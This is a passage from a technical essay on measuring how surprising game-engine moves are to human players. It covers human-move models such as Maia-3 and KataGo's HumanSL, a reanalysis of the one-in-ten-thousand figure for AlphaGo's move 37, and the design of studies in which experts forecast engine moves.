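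History helped most with weak players, while larger networks helped most with strong ones. Monroe and colleagues explain this by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Weak players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so no model can predict them very well. Strong players are more consistent, but a model has to be better at chess to predict their moves. If that is right, some of the surprise a model assigns to expert moves comes from its own weakness at chess, and the same weakness will add to the surprise it assigns to an engine's moves. Researchers therefore need to compare the model's scores on engine moves with its scores on expert moves in similar positions.

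Giving the model a game's earlier positions creates a difficulty when an engine played the game. Few move sequences in the model's training data will have resembled the engine's, and its forecast may get worse for that reason alone. Maia-3 also works without this history, because its training hid some of the earlier positions 5% of the time. Researchers can therefore run it with and without the history to see whether the surprise depends on the moves that led to the position.

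### KataGo's human network

In July 2024, the developers of the open-source Go engine KataGo released a comparable model, the Human SL ("supervised learning") network. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes it as trained on a large number of human games by players of all ranks and periods. This single network takes the players' ranks and the date as inputs, and it can predict professional games for a chosen year. The announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*, mentions a video of an earlier version in which the predictions for a few opening positions change with rank and date, in one case very sharply.

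*Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves* (Hsueh and Ikeda, 2024) tests the HumanSL network on 1,000 amateur games from each rank. Amateur Go ranks count down from about 20 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to 9 dan. The network matched 40.0% of moves by 16-kyu players and 56.3% of moves by 9-dan players. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the moves played was 0.098 for the 16-kyu players and 0.247 for the 9-dan players, which correspond to average surprisals of 3.35 and 2.02 bits.

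Hsueh and Ikeda also found that the network underestimates how often human players, especially weak ones, answer close to the opponent's last move. In one game between 1-kyu players, White replied right beside Black's last stone. The network had given that move a probability of 7.7% and a large capture elsewhere 72.0%. To correct the error, Hsueh and Ikeda multiplied each move's probability by a weight that falls with distance from the last move. This raised the probability of White's reply to 41.3% and cut its surprisal from 3.7 bits to 1.3. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points for 16-kyu players and by 1.5 points for 9-dan players. Without the correction, the network could underestimate how surprised people would be by an engine that ignores a local fight to play elsewhere.

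Hsueh and Ikeda also tested the network against ranked programs. Set to 3 kyu and always playing its most likely move, it won 97.5% of 200 games against a program of that rank. When it drew its moves at random from its forecast, it won only 38.5%. They explain the first result as a majority vote. If six players in ten find the winning move and four play a losing one, a network that always plays the most likely move will always choose the winning one. The second result is similar to that of the sampled player in the first section, except that the forecasts here are of ordinary amateurs. This result suggests that the network gives bad moves somewhat too much probability, although the programs' ranks are approximate and a player who draws each move separately cannot stick to a plan.

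Raising every probability to a power between 1.05 and 1.2 and then rescaling brought the win rates to about 50%. This corrected the network's playing strength, but not necessarily its small probabilities. A power of 1.2 turns one in ten thousand into roughly one in fifty thousand.

### Whose play, and from when

A move that is improbable under a model of club players may be routine for a grandmaster, so measuring what surprises experts requires a model of expert play. Data are scarce at that level. Only 205 of the 884,049 positions in the Maia-3 comparison come from play rated above 2850, so an accuracy estimate based on them would have a margin of error of more than seven percentage points. Monroe and colleagues added more games by very strong and very weak players for their comparisons by rating. They found that accuracy fell above about 2600, but could not say whether the best players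 are harder to predict or the model is worse at predicting them. These are Lichess blitz ratings, which are not on the same scale as tournament ratings.

A researcher could model one named grandmaster instead. Earlier methods needed about 5,000 games by a player before they improved on a general model, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Tang and colleagues adapted Maia-2 to a varied set of players with long records, then started each new player's model from that of the most similar player in the set. With 20 games per new player, this raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%. Because the gain is small, most studies could use a model of the whole expert population, unless they measure how surprised a particular opponent was.

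The dates of the training games matter because experts now study with engines. A model fitted to recent games may give a fairly high probability to an engine-like move that would have startled players a decade earlier. KataGo's network has separate settings for amateur play before and after AlphaZero's style of opening became popular, and yearly settings for professionals from 1800 to 2023. But the same weights serve all of these years, so modern habits could still affect a forecast for 2015. The safest way to measure how surprising a move was when an engine played it is to train only on games from before that date. Maia-3 cannot stand in for players who grew up without engines, because its training games start in 2023.

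Several models can be combined by averaging their probabilities. If one model gives a move 1% and another gives it 0.01%, the average is 0.505%, or 7.6 bits of surprisal, compared with 6.6 and 13.3 bits for the two models separately. Averaging limits the effect of one model wrongly giving a move a near-zero probability, and the spread between the models' surprisals gives a rough error bar. Hsueh and Ikeda blended the human network with KataGo's ordinary self-play network and improved accuracy on professional games from 55.5% to 56.8% for 2012 and from 56.6% to 58.6% for 2022. But a blend like this mixes an engine's move preferences into the forecast of human play, which could make engine moves look less surprising than they are. Researchers should at least choose the weights using only human games, before they look at any of the engine's moves.

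### Blitz and slow games

Each player in a Lichess blitz game has between three and eight minutes. Five minutes for 40 moves is 7.5 seconds a move, whereas a grandmaster in a slow tournament game may spend twenty minutes on one move. A model trained on blitz learns which moves strong players think of quickly. It may give very little probability to a quiet move or a sacrifice that the same players would find with time to calculate, and too much to hasty mistakes that they would then reject. Its surprisal for an engine's deepest moves would then overstate how surprising those moves are to a grandmaster who has had time to think.

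A network that produces its forecast in one step can miss moves that strong players find by calculating. There is some indirect evidence for this. Search made Maia worse at predicting players rated 1100 to 1900, but it made Allie slightly better, and the blend with a self-play network helped predict Go professionals' moves. None of these results compares the same players' fast and slow games, so the size of the error is unknown.

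Training a large network on slow games alone is difficult because there are far fewer of them than fast ones. A model with only a few parameters needs much less data. *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2015) uses such a model, which takes as inputs an engine's values for the moves and a few numbers that describe the player's skill. Regan said in 2024 that the model has no pieces and no board geometry.

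Let xᵢ be the amount by which move i is worse than the best move, scaled down when one side is far ahead. The model calculates

zᵢ = (xᵢ/s)ᶜ and pᵢ = p₁^exp(zᵢ),

where p₁ is the probability of the best move and the model chooses it so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter s describes how sensitive the player is to small differences in value, and c mainly controls how often he makes large mistakes. If the best move has a probability of 0.576 and another move has z = 1.27, the exponent is 3.56 and the second move gets 0.576^3.56, or 14%. Regan fits s and c for each rating level. One of his samples, of slow games between players rated about 2050, had 26,450 positions, a tiny number by Maia's standards.

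The formula always gives the best move the highest probability, whatever the player's rating, which is a drawback for measuring surprise. An engine that always played the move its evaluator considered best would never produce a top-1 miss, even with a move that nearly every human would dismiss. The model can estimate how often people find the best move in positions with similar values, but not whether a particular best move looks wrong to them.

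### When a model rules out moves that people play

Regan tried to remove this limitation by adding a quantity called swing, which measures how a move's value changes as the engine searches deeper. People tend to play moves that look good at first but turn out badly, and to miss moves whose value appears only late in the search. With swing included, the model could predict that a player would prefer an inferior move, and these predictions were often correct.

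It also gave almost no probability to moves that people played. In *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), Regan lists the forecasts for an opening position that had occurred in 911 recorded games.

| Black's 11th move | Share of the 911 games | Original model | Model with swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn to b6 | 75.0% | 34.8% | 56.8% |
| Rook to d8 | 10.3% | 7.5% | 1 in 100 million |
| Knight to d5 | 1.3% | 5.1% | 1 in 100 million |
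| Knight to g4 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.2% |

Regan had set a minimum probability of one in 100 million, and without it the figures would have been even lower. The rook move has a surprisal of 26.6 bits under the new model and 3.3 bits according to how often people played it. The comparison isn't exact, because the recorded players had various ratings and many knew the position from books, while the model described players rated about 2050. But the model also gave a low probability to a move played far from any known opening. In that game, Black chose one of two moves that the engine rated as equally good, and the model had given it less than a 1-in-5,000 chance.

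The new model had looked excellent on the usual tests. Regan had fitted it to totals, such as how often players played the engine's first or second choice, and by one of his measures it matched them five to ten times more closely than the old model typically did. But totals can hide errors in single positions. Suppose players choose the second-best move 10% of the time in each of two positions. A model that gives it 20% in one position and zero in the other is wrong about both, yet gets the total exactly right.

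Adding the log score to the fit helped only a little. He announced an extended, more accurate version of the model in *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019). His slides *Data Science Lessons From a Predictive Chess Model* describe millions of randomised trials with "Frankenstein Players", which check that the model's statistics follow the normal curve at every rating level. That is the right test for detecting cheats, who have to be caught over many moves, but it does not show that the model's forecast for a single rare move is accurate.

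Networks such as Maia-3 are less likely to fail so badly, because training on the log score heavily penalizes a near-zero forecast whenever someone plays the move. Moderate errors carry a smaller penalty. If people play a move once in 1,000 times and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, the error adds only about 0.002 bits to the average score in that position, against a typical score of 2 bits. It has no effect on move-matching accuracy. Monroe and colleagues report accuracy and perplexity (the average surprisal expressed as a number of equally likely moves), but they don't report checking whether people play low-probability moves as often as the model predicts.

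### The cost of checking rare moves

Models of human play give famous engine moves very low probabilities. The figure usually quoted for AlphaGo's move 37 is one in ten thousand, which comes from a network trained on human games. To check forecasts of that size, a researcher collects many candidate moves that the model rated at about one in ten thousand and counts how many the players chose. If the forecasts are accurate, about 25 of 250,000 such moves should have been played. Chance makes a count like this vary by about its square root, which is 5, so the relative error is about 20%. Forecasts of 1% need only 2,500 candidate moves for the same precision.

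An error of 20% is tolerable, since it changes a surprisal of 13.3 bits by only about 0.3. One position can supply several unlikely moves, so 250,000 candidates can come from fewer positions. The harder problem is that the engine picks the strong moves from among these candidates. Most moves that the model rates at one in ten thousand are blunders that no expert would play. A few are strong moves that the model misjudges, and experts may find those much more often. The forecasts can therefore be perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole but far too low for the strong moves.

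Researchers should therefore repeat the check on the engine's first choices, but there are too few data to test very low forecasts. Suppose that, in a sample the size of Regan's (26,450 positions), the model forecasts a probability of about one in ten thousand that a player will choose the engine's first choice in 1% of positions. That gives about 265 such moves, and the expected number played is 0.03. If the players chose none of them, a researcher could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 1.1%. This would support a surprisal of at least 6.5 bits for such moves, about half of the 13.3 bits implied by the model's forecast.

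### Testing the model on held-out expert games

A validation along these lines would go through the following steps before anyone looked at the engine's moves.

1. Define the experts, for example players with tournament ratings above 2600 in slow games from 2023 to 2025. Fit the model on earlier games and reserve later ones for testing. Keep each game whole, and reserve some players entirely, so that the model cannot benefit from knowing their habits.
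2. Remove memorised openings, moves made in time trouble and positions with only one legal move. Regan's cheating tests also leave out positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead. Apply the same rules later to the engine's games.
3. Calculate the average log and Brier scores on the reserved games, and compare them with those of a simpler model, such as one that ignores ratings. The average excess surprisal of the experts' moves should be close to zero.
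4. Group the candidate moves by forecast probability: above 10%, from 1% to 10%, from 0.1% to 1%, and so on. In each group, compare the number of moves that the experts played with the sum of the forecasts. Estimate the error by resampling whole games, because moves from one game are not independent. Then repeat the count for the first choices of a strong engine that is not the one under study.
5. If the forecasts in a group are too high or too low, fit a correction on half of the reserved games and test it on the other half. Set the minimum probability no lower than the counts can support, and report anything rarer as "at least" that many bits.
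6. Run the same test on blitz games by the same players. If the model is accurate there but gives too little probability to the strong moves they find in slow games, it is measuring surprise at a glance, and its figures for the engine need correcting before anyone applies them to considered play.

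## What the one-in-ten-thousand figure for AlphaGo's move 37 means

AlphaGo, a Go program built by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, is probably the best-known surprising move by any engine, and accounts of it usually give the odds of a human playing it. Google, which owned DeepMind, wrote after the match that "based on our data" those odds were 1 in 10,000.

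### Where the number comes from

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players normally do this to a stone on the third line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it to one on the fourth. In the documentary *AlphaGo*, which Coconote has transcribed, one commentator calls the move very surprising, another says he thought it was a mistake, and a third says he doesn't know whether it is good or bad. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, calls it a big shock and says humans would never play it because "it's just bad", though he can't say why. As the game went on, he changed his mind and came to think the stone linked all the earlier ones together. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply, when he would normally have taken one or two.

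David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, explains in the film that he looked inside the program because the commentators had said almost unanimously that no human would have chosen the move. He found a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a human player would make it. This figure is a model's forecast. Google's phrase "based on our data" might suggest a count of past games, but the position was new, so there were no games to count.

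Later versions of the claim are less precise. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", without specifying that this is the chance of a human playing it. Read literally, that would be wrong, because AlphaGo's search favoured the move and AlphaGo played it. On an exhibition page at Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui repeats the figure but also says that no experienced human would ever have played the move. That overstates the figure, which, if accurate, means that about one in 10,000 players of the kind the model describes would have played move 37 in that position.

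### The network behind it

The figure almost certainly came from AlphaGo's model of human moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues describe this model in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* as a 13-layer neural network called the supervised policy network. Its data were 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go server, played by people with KGS ranks of 6 to 9 dan. Its input is a stack of 48 grids that mark features such as each stone's colour, how recently it was played and how many empty points adjoin its group.

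On a million positions kept out of training, the network's top prediction matched the human move 57.0% of the time. This result came from a large version that averaged its predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of the board and was too slow to be useful in play. The version used in the match against Fan Hui scored 55.4%. Against Lee, AlphaGo used a larger network that had been trained for longer, which DeepMind has not released.

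The figure also reflects the humans in the training games, who were strong players on a website, many of them amateurs. Of these games, 35.4% were handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. Lee was one of the best professionals in the world. According to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), both sides used their full two hours in game 2 and went into overtime, far longer than most online games last. The chance that a professional with that much time would play move 37 could be higher or lower than one in ten thousand.

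Silver and colleagues also did not report whether the network's small probabilities were calibrated, though they had the data to check. If each of the million test positions had offered one move rated at 1 in 10,000, and those ratings were calibrated, the players should have chosen about 100 of those moves. The paper shows the network's forecast for one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, but only the probabilities above 0.1%, which is ten times the figure for move 37. The accounts that quote the figure don't give the probabilities of the other moves in the position, so nobody can calculate the entropy of the forecast or tell how move 37 ranked.

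In September 2016, DeepMind published commentaries on all five games by Fan Hui and two other professionals (American Go E-Journal, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries*, 2016). The commentaries include some of AlphaGo's real-time assessments, which help explain what it preferred, but checking the one-in-ten-thousand figure requires AlphaGo's forecasts of human moves.

It is also unclear whether Silver read the network's raw output. AlphaGo's search adjusted the probabilities before using them, with what the paper calls a softmax temperature of 0.67. That usually means raising each probability to the power 1/0.67, or about 1.5, and then rescaling them all, which makes small probabilities smaller. If Silver read the adjusted figure of 1 in 10,000, the move's raw probability would have been between 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000, a surprisal of only 9 or 10 bits. If 0.67 was itself the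 power, the adjustment made small probabilities larger, and the raw probability would have been even lower than 1 in 10,000.

### How the search could choose such a move

The forecast of human play told AlphaGo where to look first. Silver and colleagues had trained a stronger policy network by self-play, but AlphaGo did better with the human one guiding its search, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves. The search ran many simulations of how the game might continue. At each step it followed the move a with the highest total of

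Q(a) + 5 × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that include move a, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is the predicted probability that a person would play the move, N is the number of simulations from the position so far, and n(a) is the number that have tried the move. The second term adds a bonus that is larger for moves that people are likely to play and for moves that the search has rarely tried.

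Suppose the favourite has a human probability of 40% and an average result of 0.10, which means a 55% chance of winning, and has received nearly all the simulations. Move 37 has a probability of 0.0001, no simulations and a starting value of 0. Its bonus is 0.0005 × √N, which grows as the search simulates other moves. After about 48,000 simulations, the bonus overtakes the favourite's total, and the search tries move 37 for the first time.

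How soon the program first tries a move depends heavily on the starting value it gives to untried moves. McAllester (2017), in *AlphaGo*, a set of lecture slides, points out that the paper does not explain how the program sets this value. With a starting value of −1 instead of 0, the first try would come after about 4.8 million simulations. The largest machine used against Fan Hui had 1,202 processors, and each processor thread could play out about 1,000 games a second, so at full speed it could have run even that many simulations in about four seconds.

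Once the search has tried the move, the human forecast matters less. Each simulation ends with two estimates of who is winning, one from a value network and one from a fast play-out to the end of the game, and the program averages them. If move 37 averages 0.16 and the favourite 0.10, the search keeps returning to move 37, and its bonus shrinks with every visit. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. In matches it also searched for longer when the most visited move did not have the best average, so that a good move found late could still gain enough visits to be played.

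Bailey (2017) argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move's high value must have come from the value network, which had learned from self-play, and not from the fast play-outs, since those imitated human moves. Bailey also notes that the search had random elements, so the same program might have played a different move from the same position.

### 13.3 bits, compared with a random move

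A probability of 1 in 10,000 is a surprisal of 13.3 bits. When AlphaGo played move 37, the board had 36 stones and about 325 empty points. Picking an empty point at random would have produced the same move with a probability of about 1 in 325, or 8.3 bits. The human-move model therefore gave move 37 a probability about 31 times lower than random choice would.

A probability of 1 in 10,000 is less remarkable than it sounds. In most Go positions, a good model puts nearly all of its probability on a few moves, so hundreds of others must fall far below the average of 1 in 325. Suppose, for illustration, that 250 of the 325 available moves were poor and that each had a probability of 1 in 100,000. Move 37 would then have been ten times as likely as most of the available moves and would have ranked in the top 75.

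### How often a match should contain such a move

In the same illustration, the 250 poor moves have a combined probability of 0.25%, so a player who drew every move at random from the model's forecasts would make about 2.5 of them per 1,000 moves. The five games between AlphaGo and Lee lasted 186, 211, 176, 180 and 280 moves, or 1,033 in all. If both sides had chosen their moves this way, the match should have contained about 2.6 moves at least as improbable as move 37.

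The tail probabilities are assumed, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Assumed probability of each of the 250 poor moves | Expected number in 1,033 moves | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 26 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.6 | 92% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.26 | 23% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.026 | 2.5% |

We can't tell which row is closest to the truth without the model's full distribution. If either of the first two is right, a move with a probability as low as move 37's would be ordinary in a match of this length, even if both players' moves followed the model's predicted probabilities.

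But almost all of those moves would be bad. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, says on the Google Arts & Culture page that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, but a creative move also has to work. If one in 250 of the improbable moves were strong, the random player in the second row would find a strong one about once in a hundred matches. The 1 in 10,000 figure doesn't show whether move 37 was strong.

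A further problem with using any famous move as evidence is that people single it out because it was surprising. Only two of the match's 1,033 moves have widely quoted probabilities, and people were already marvelling at both. Those two numbers give no information about the other 516 moves that AlphaGo made. If those moves averaged 2 bits of surprisal, including move 37 would raise the average by about 0.02 bits. AlphaGo also played many other games, including 60 fast ones online against strong opponents, and the most striking move from any of them could have become the famous example. Picking the moves with the lowest forecast probabilities also tends to pick those that the model forecast badly, and the previous section explained why such errors are hard to detect for strong moves.

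### Lee Sedol's move 78

Google gives the same 1 in 10,000 chance for a move by Lee, the 78th of game 4. AlphaGo was ahead when Lee wedged a stone between two of its stones in the centre, and he went on to win. The film shows the DeepMind team looking up the move's probability afterwards and reading out 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000. That is 13.8 bits, slightly more than the usual figure for move 37, and it means that Google's "1 in 10,000" is rounded. If the figure for move 37 was also rounded to the nearest hundredth of a percent, the move's surprisal could be anywhere between 12.7 and 14.3 bits.

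A probability this low cannot by itself show that a move is superhuman, because Lee played a move in the same match that was at least as improbable by the same measure. He told the team it was the only move he had considered, so the probability that he would play it must have been close to one by the time he did. The forecast for a strong KGS player was therefore a very poor forecast for Lee in that position, with that much at stake.

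Lee Sedol's wedge in game 4 may have succeeded partly because of its low probability. A contributor to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* recalls an interview in which Hassabis put the probability below 1 in 10,000, and suggests that AlphaGo had therefore run few simulations of the wedge before Lee played it. This is plausible under the selection formula, because AlphaGo used the same forecast of human play for its opponent's replies as for its own moves, and it could fail to prepare for a reply it rarely examined.

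Lee's wedge was surprising and beat AlphaGo, but analysis with stronger engines suggests it probably would not have beaten the best possible defence. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reviews the game with KataGo, which keeps a comfortable lead in the continuation. When one player gave the position to an early version of Leela Zero, another open-source engine, it never chose the wedge, even after about 5 million simulations.

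### Later verdicts on move 37

DeepMind still presents move 37 as a turning point. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive because, about a hundred moves later, the stone proved to be ideally placed and helped AlphaGo win.

According to KataGo's main developer, modern engines' evaluation of the game hardly changes over move 37 and the next few moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had alternatives that were about equally good. This does not count against move 37, because an engine's evaluation already assumes good play, so even the best move can only preserve it. But if several other moves would also have preserved it, move 37 did not win the game on its own.

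The developer also reports that a recent KataGo network, which learned mainly from self-play, gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. That is a surprisal of 2 bits, compared with 13.3 for the model of KGS players. To a forecaster trained on engine play, move 37 is one of the obvious candidates. This is better evidence than the original figure for the idea that AlphaGo had found a kind of move that engines often play and people had neglected, because it comes from a separate program.

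### Repeating the calculation

Nobody seems to have published a recalculation of either figure using a newer model of human moves, although anyone with a graphics card could do one. KataGo's Human SL network is the natural choice because it can be set to a particular year, and so can predict how professionals would have played just before the match.

The researcher would load game 2 up to move 36 and game 4 up to move 77, including the earlier moves as well as the final position, because people often respond near the last stone. The researcher should run the network without search or temperature adjustment and average its forecasts over the eight orientations of the board. The main result would use the setting for professionals in 2015. Adding the setting for strong amateurs would come closer to DeepMind's original forecaster, and a setting from after 2016 would show whether the move has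 since become more familiar. For each setting, the researcher should publish the whole distribution, which would supply the rank and entropy missing from the 2016 accounts.

Two positions are not enough. The same program can score all 1,033 moves of the match in a few minutes. The researcher could then score perhaps 1,000 professional games from 2015, or about 200,000 moves, and count the moves to which the program gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. This would replace the assumed rate of 2.5 per 1,000 with an observed one, and the researcher could check whether AlphaGo made such moves more often than professionals do.

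The match alone would not show whether AlphaGo makes such moves more often than Lee. Suppose AlphaGo made five and Lee made one. If both were equally likely to make them, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 22% of the time, so the comparison would need AlphaGo's other games.

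## Asking human experts to predict the system's moves

Running KataGo's human network on the AlphaGo match would show how unlikely a human was to play move 37, but not how likely an expert thought AlphaGo was to play it. Experts who have studied engines may predict an engine's moves better than their own play suggests. The only way to find out is to ask them for probabilities before they see the engine's move.

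### "What would you play?" and "What will the engine play?"

A grandmaster may see a long-term sacrifice that he would never risk and still think the engine might well play it. In the four-move position from the second section, suppose he gives the fourth move a 1% chance if a top human is to move and a 10% chance if the engine is. When the engine plays it, the surprisal is 6.64 bits under the first forecast and 3.32 bits under the second. The first figure measures how far the engine departs from human play, and the second measures how badly the grandmaster predicted the engine. The claim that a stronger player's moves are unpredictable is about the second figure, because the amateur in Yudkowsky's example knows he is watching Kasparov.

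Experts also need to know which engine they are forecasting. In Regan's tests, described in *Predicating Predictivity*, strong engines agree with each other on barely 75–80% of moves, so a perfect forecast of one engine's moves would often be wrong about another's.

### Choosing the positions

Researchers have to fix a rule for choosing positions before they look at the engine's moves. For example, they might take one random position from each of several hundred recent grandmaster games. If they instead start from moves that astonished commentators, the moves will surprise experts because they were selected for being surprising.

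In *Turing tests in chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) chose starting positions for an experiment on recognising engines. They took positions after nine moves and kept those that Stockfish rated within a pawn of equal. Each side had to have moved at least two pawns and developed at least two knights or bishops, and positions with forced moves were excluded. In a prediction study, excluding forced moves would lower the experts' measured accuracy, because it removes positions that everyone predicts correctly.

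Positions from grandmaster games are useful because each comes with a move by a top human player. The researcher runs the engine on the same position to get its move, and hides both moves from the experts. The experts' surprise at the human move is the baseline for their surprise at the engine's move.

A sample of positions from human games will include few of the unusual ones that engines reach. A second sample from the engine's own games would cover those, with each position matched to one from a human game at a similar stage and with a similar evaluation. The games should be new to the experts, who have already studied many of AlphaZero's. After each forecast, the researcher should ask whether the expert recognised the game, and drop the position if so.

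### Hiding who made the move

Experts who know that an engine chose the move may look for strange moves they would otherwise ignore. Knowing the source can also affect how people judge the play after the game. In a survey reported in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), a player with a rating of 2004 who had faced the human-move model Allie said that knowing it was a bot had affected his opinion of its play.

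But if the expert gives only one forecast for a move of unknown origin, it blends his views of two players. At even odds, the grandmaster in the example above would give the fourth move 5.5%, or 4.18 bits, which matches his forecast for neither player. He should therefore give two forecasts for every position, one assuming the hidden move is the engine's and one assuming it is the human's. A coin toss decides which move counts for payment, and the researcher keeps the result secret until the session ends. The expert then has a reason to take equal care over both forecasts, and the researcher can score both moves whichever way the coin falls. The researcher can also ask what the expert himself would play, which takes only a few seconds more.

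### Recording the forecast

The expert lists the moves he thinks possible, gives each a probability and assigns the remainder to "another move". A computer saves the forecast before showing him anything, because once an expert has seen why a move works, he can easily find reasons for it and may sincerely believe that he half expected it. Fan Hui's opinion of move 37 changed within a single game. The researcher should not supply a list of moves to choose from, since the expert could guess that a strange move on the list was the system's.

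"Another move" needs its own scoring rule. If the expert leaves 5% for the 25 legal moves he did not list, and the engine plays one of them, the surprisal is at least log₂(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits. Spreading the 5% evenly gives each unlisted move 0.2% and a surprisal of 8.97 bits. A human-move model could divide the 5% more realistically, but the result would then depend partly on the model. Reporting both 4.32 and 8.97 bits is safest.

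Experts should be paid according to a score that divides the probability they give to "another move" evenly among the moves they didn't list. If "another move" counted as a single outcome, an expert could list no moves, put 100% on it and earn a perfect score in every position.

The researcher should also record thinking time, and could ask for one forecast after 30 seconds and another after five minutes. Comparing the two would show how much calculation reduces surprise, which can't be measured with a model trained on blitz games. Experts should work under supervision without an engine, because an engine that agrees with the hidden one 75–80% of the time would reveal most of the answers. A separate group could use engines openly.

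### Paying for accuracy

If experts are paid by a proper score, such as the Brier or log score, they can expect to earn the most by reporting their honest probabilities. Suppose the researcher pays €2 per position minus the Brier score in euros. An expert who believes that the four moves have chances of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% expects to earn €1.46 by reporting those probabilities, and €1.20 by assigning 100% to the most likely move.

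The incentive to report accurately is weak for small probabilities. If the same expert reports 0.1% instead of 1% for the fourth move and adds the difference to the third, he loses less than a fiftieth of a cent on average. The log score penalizes such errors more heavily, but the researcher has to cap the penalty. Under either score, experts' figures below about 1% are probably rough.

A prize for the best total score would weaken the incentive to forecast honestly, because taking risks improves a forecaster's chance of finishing first. It may also reward luck. *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters* (von Hippel) describes an online survey in which more than 10,000 people judged whether cheating had occurred in each of seven games. The 45 participants who got all seven right won prizes, but if 10,000 people had guessed by tossing coins, about 78 would have done the same.

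### How many positions

For each position, the researcher subtracts the surprisal of the grandmaster's move, under the human column, from the surprisal of the engine's move, under the engine column. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of δ bits with the usual two-sided 5% test, the study needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

pairs, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences. If σ is 3 bits and δ is 0.5 bits, n is 7.84 × 9/0.25, or about 280.

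| Average difference to detect | σ = 2 bits | σ = 3 bits | σ = 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 bits | 500 | 1,130 | 2,010 |
| 0.5 bits | 130 | 280 | 500 |
| 1 bit | 30 | 70 | 130 |

The 3-bit figure is an assumption. A pilot with 40 pairs would estimate σ to within about 20%, and so the required number of pairs to within about 40%.

In many positions the two hidden moves will be the same. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Stockfish matched the moves of players rated 1100 to 1900 between 33% and 41% of the time, and it presumably matches grandmasters more often. Dropping these positions would exaggerate the average difference. If 40% of pairs had no difference and the average difference over all pairs was 0.5 bits, the average over the rest would be 0.83 bits.

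The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the researcher took ten positions from each game and the differences within a game had a correlation of 0.1, the study would need 1.9 times as many pairs, or about 540. Taking one position per game avoids this.

At five minutes each, 280 positions take about 23 hours, so ten grandmasters could each forecast a different 28 in 2 hours 20 minutes. If all ten forecast the same 28 positions, the total would still be 280 forecasts, but one unusual position would affect ten of them. Finding enough strong players is realistic. *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)* describes an experiment with 24 Spanish players rated 2100 to 2500, though most grandmasters are stronger than that.

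The researcher should also compare excess surprisal between the two columns, in case the experts simply spread their probabilities more widely for the engine.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's moves

None of the studies described here had professionals assign probabilities to a superhuman engine's moves. The closest is an experiment by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), described in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that accompany its preference for one plan over another, and tried to teach these "concepts" to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

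Each of the four grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions for the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions (25%) before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. One improved from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

The improvement is less certain than Schut and colleagues suggest. Performance rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three, with an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept. They give a standard error of 0.12, but with those counts it should be at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. They acknowledge that the lesson may simply have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped test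 this.

The 25% doesn't measure how often world champions would predict AlphaZero's moves in ordinary positions. The researchers searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then kept only concepts that another network could learn and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They also asked the grandmasters to solve the positions, not to predict AlphaZero's moves, and counted only AlphaZero's move as correct.

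In one position, a grandmaster missed AlphaZero's move but anticipated part of its plan. He developed White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero put it on g5, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work.

The gains after the lesson are a reason to withhold the answers until a forecasting session ends, since experts might otherwise learn about the engine while they are still making predictions. A second session after they have studied the answers could measure how quickly an engine's moves stop being surprising.

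### Lay people predicting a program's choices

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked non-experts to predict a program's choices before revealing them. The program had learned a simple strategy game by reinforcement learning, adjusting its choices according to the points they earned. At each of 14 decisions, it had to attack one of four regions of the map, and 124 students with no background in AI predicted which one.

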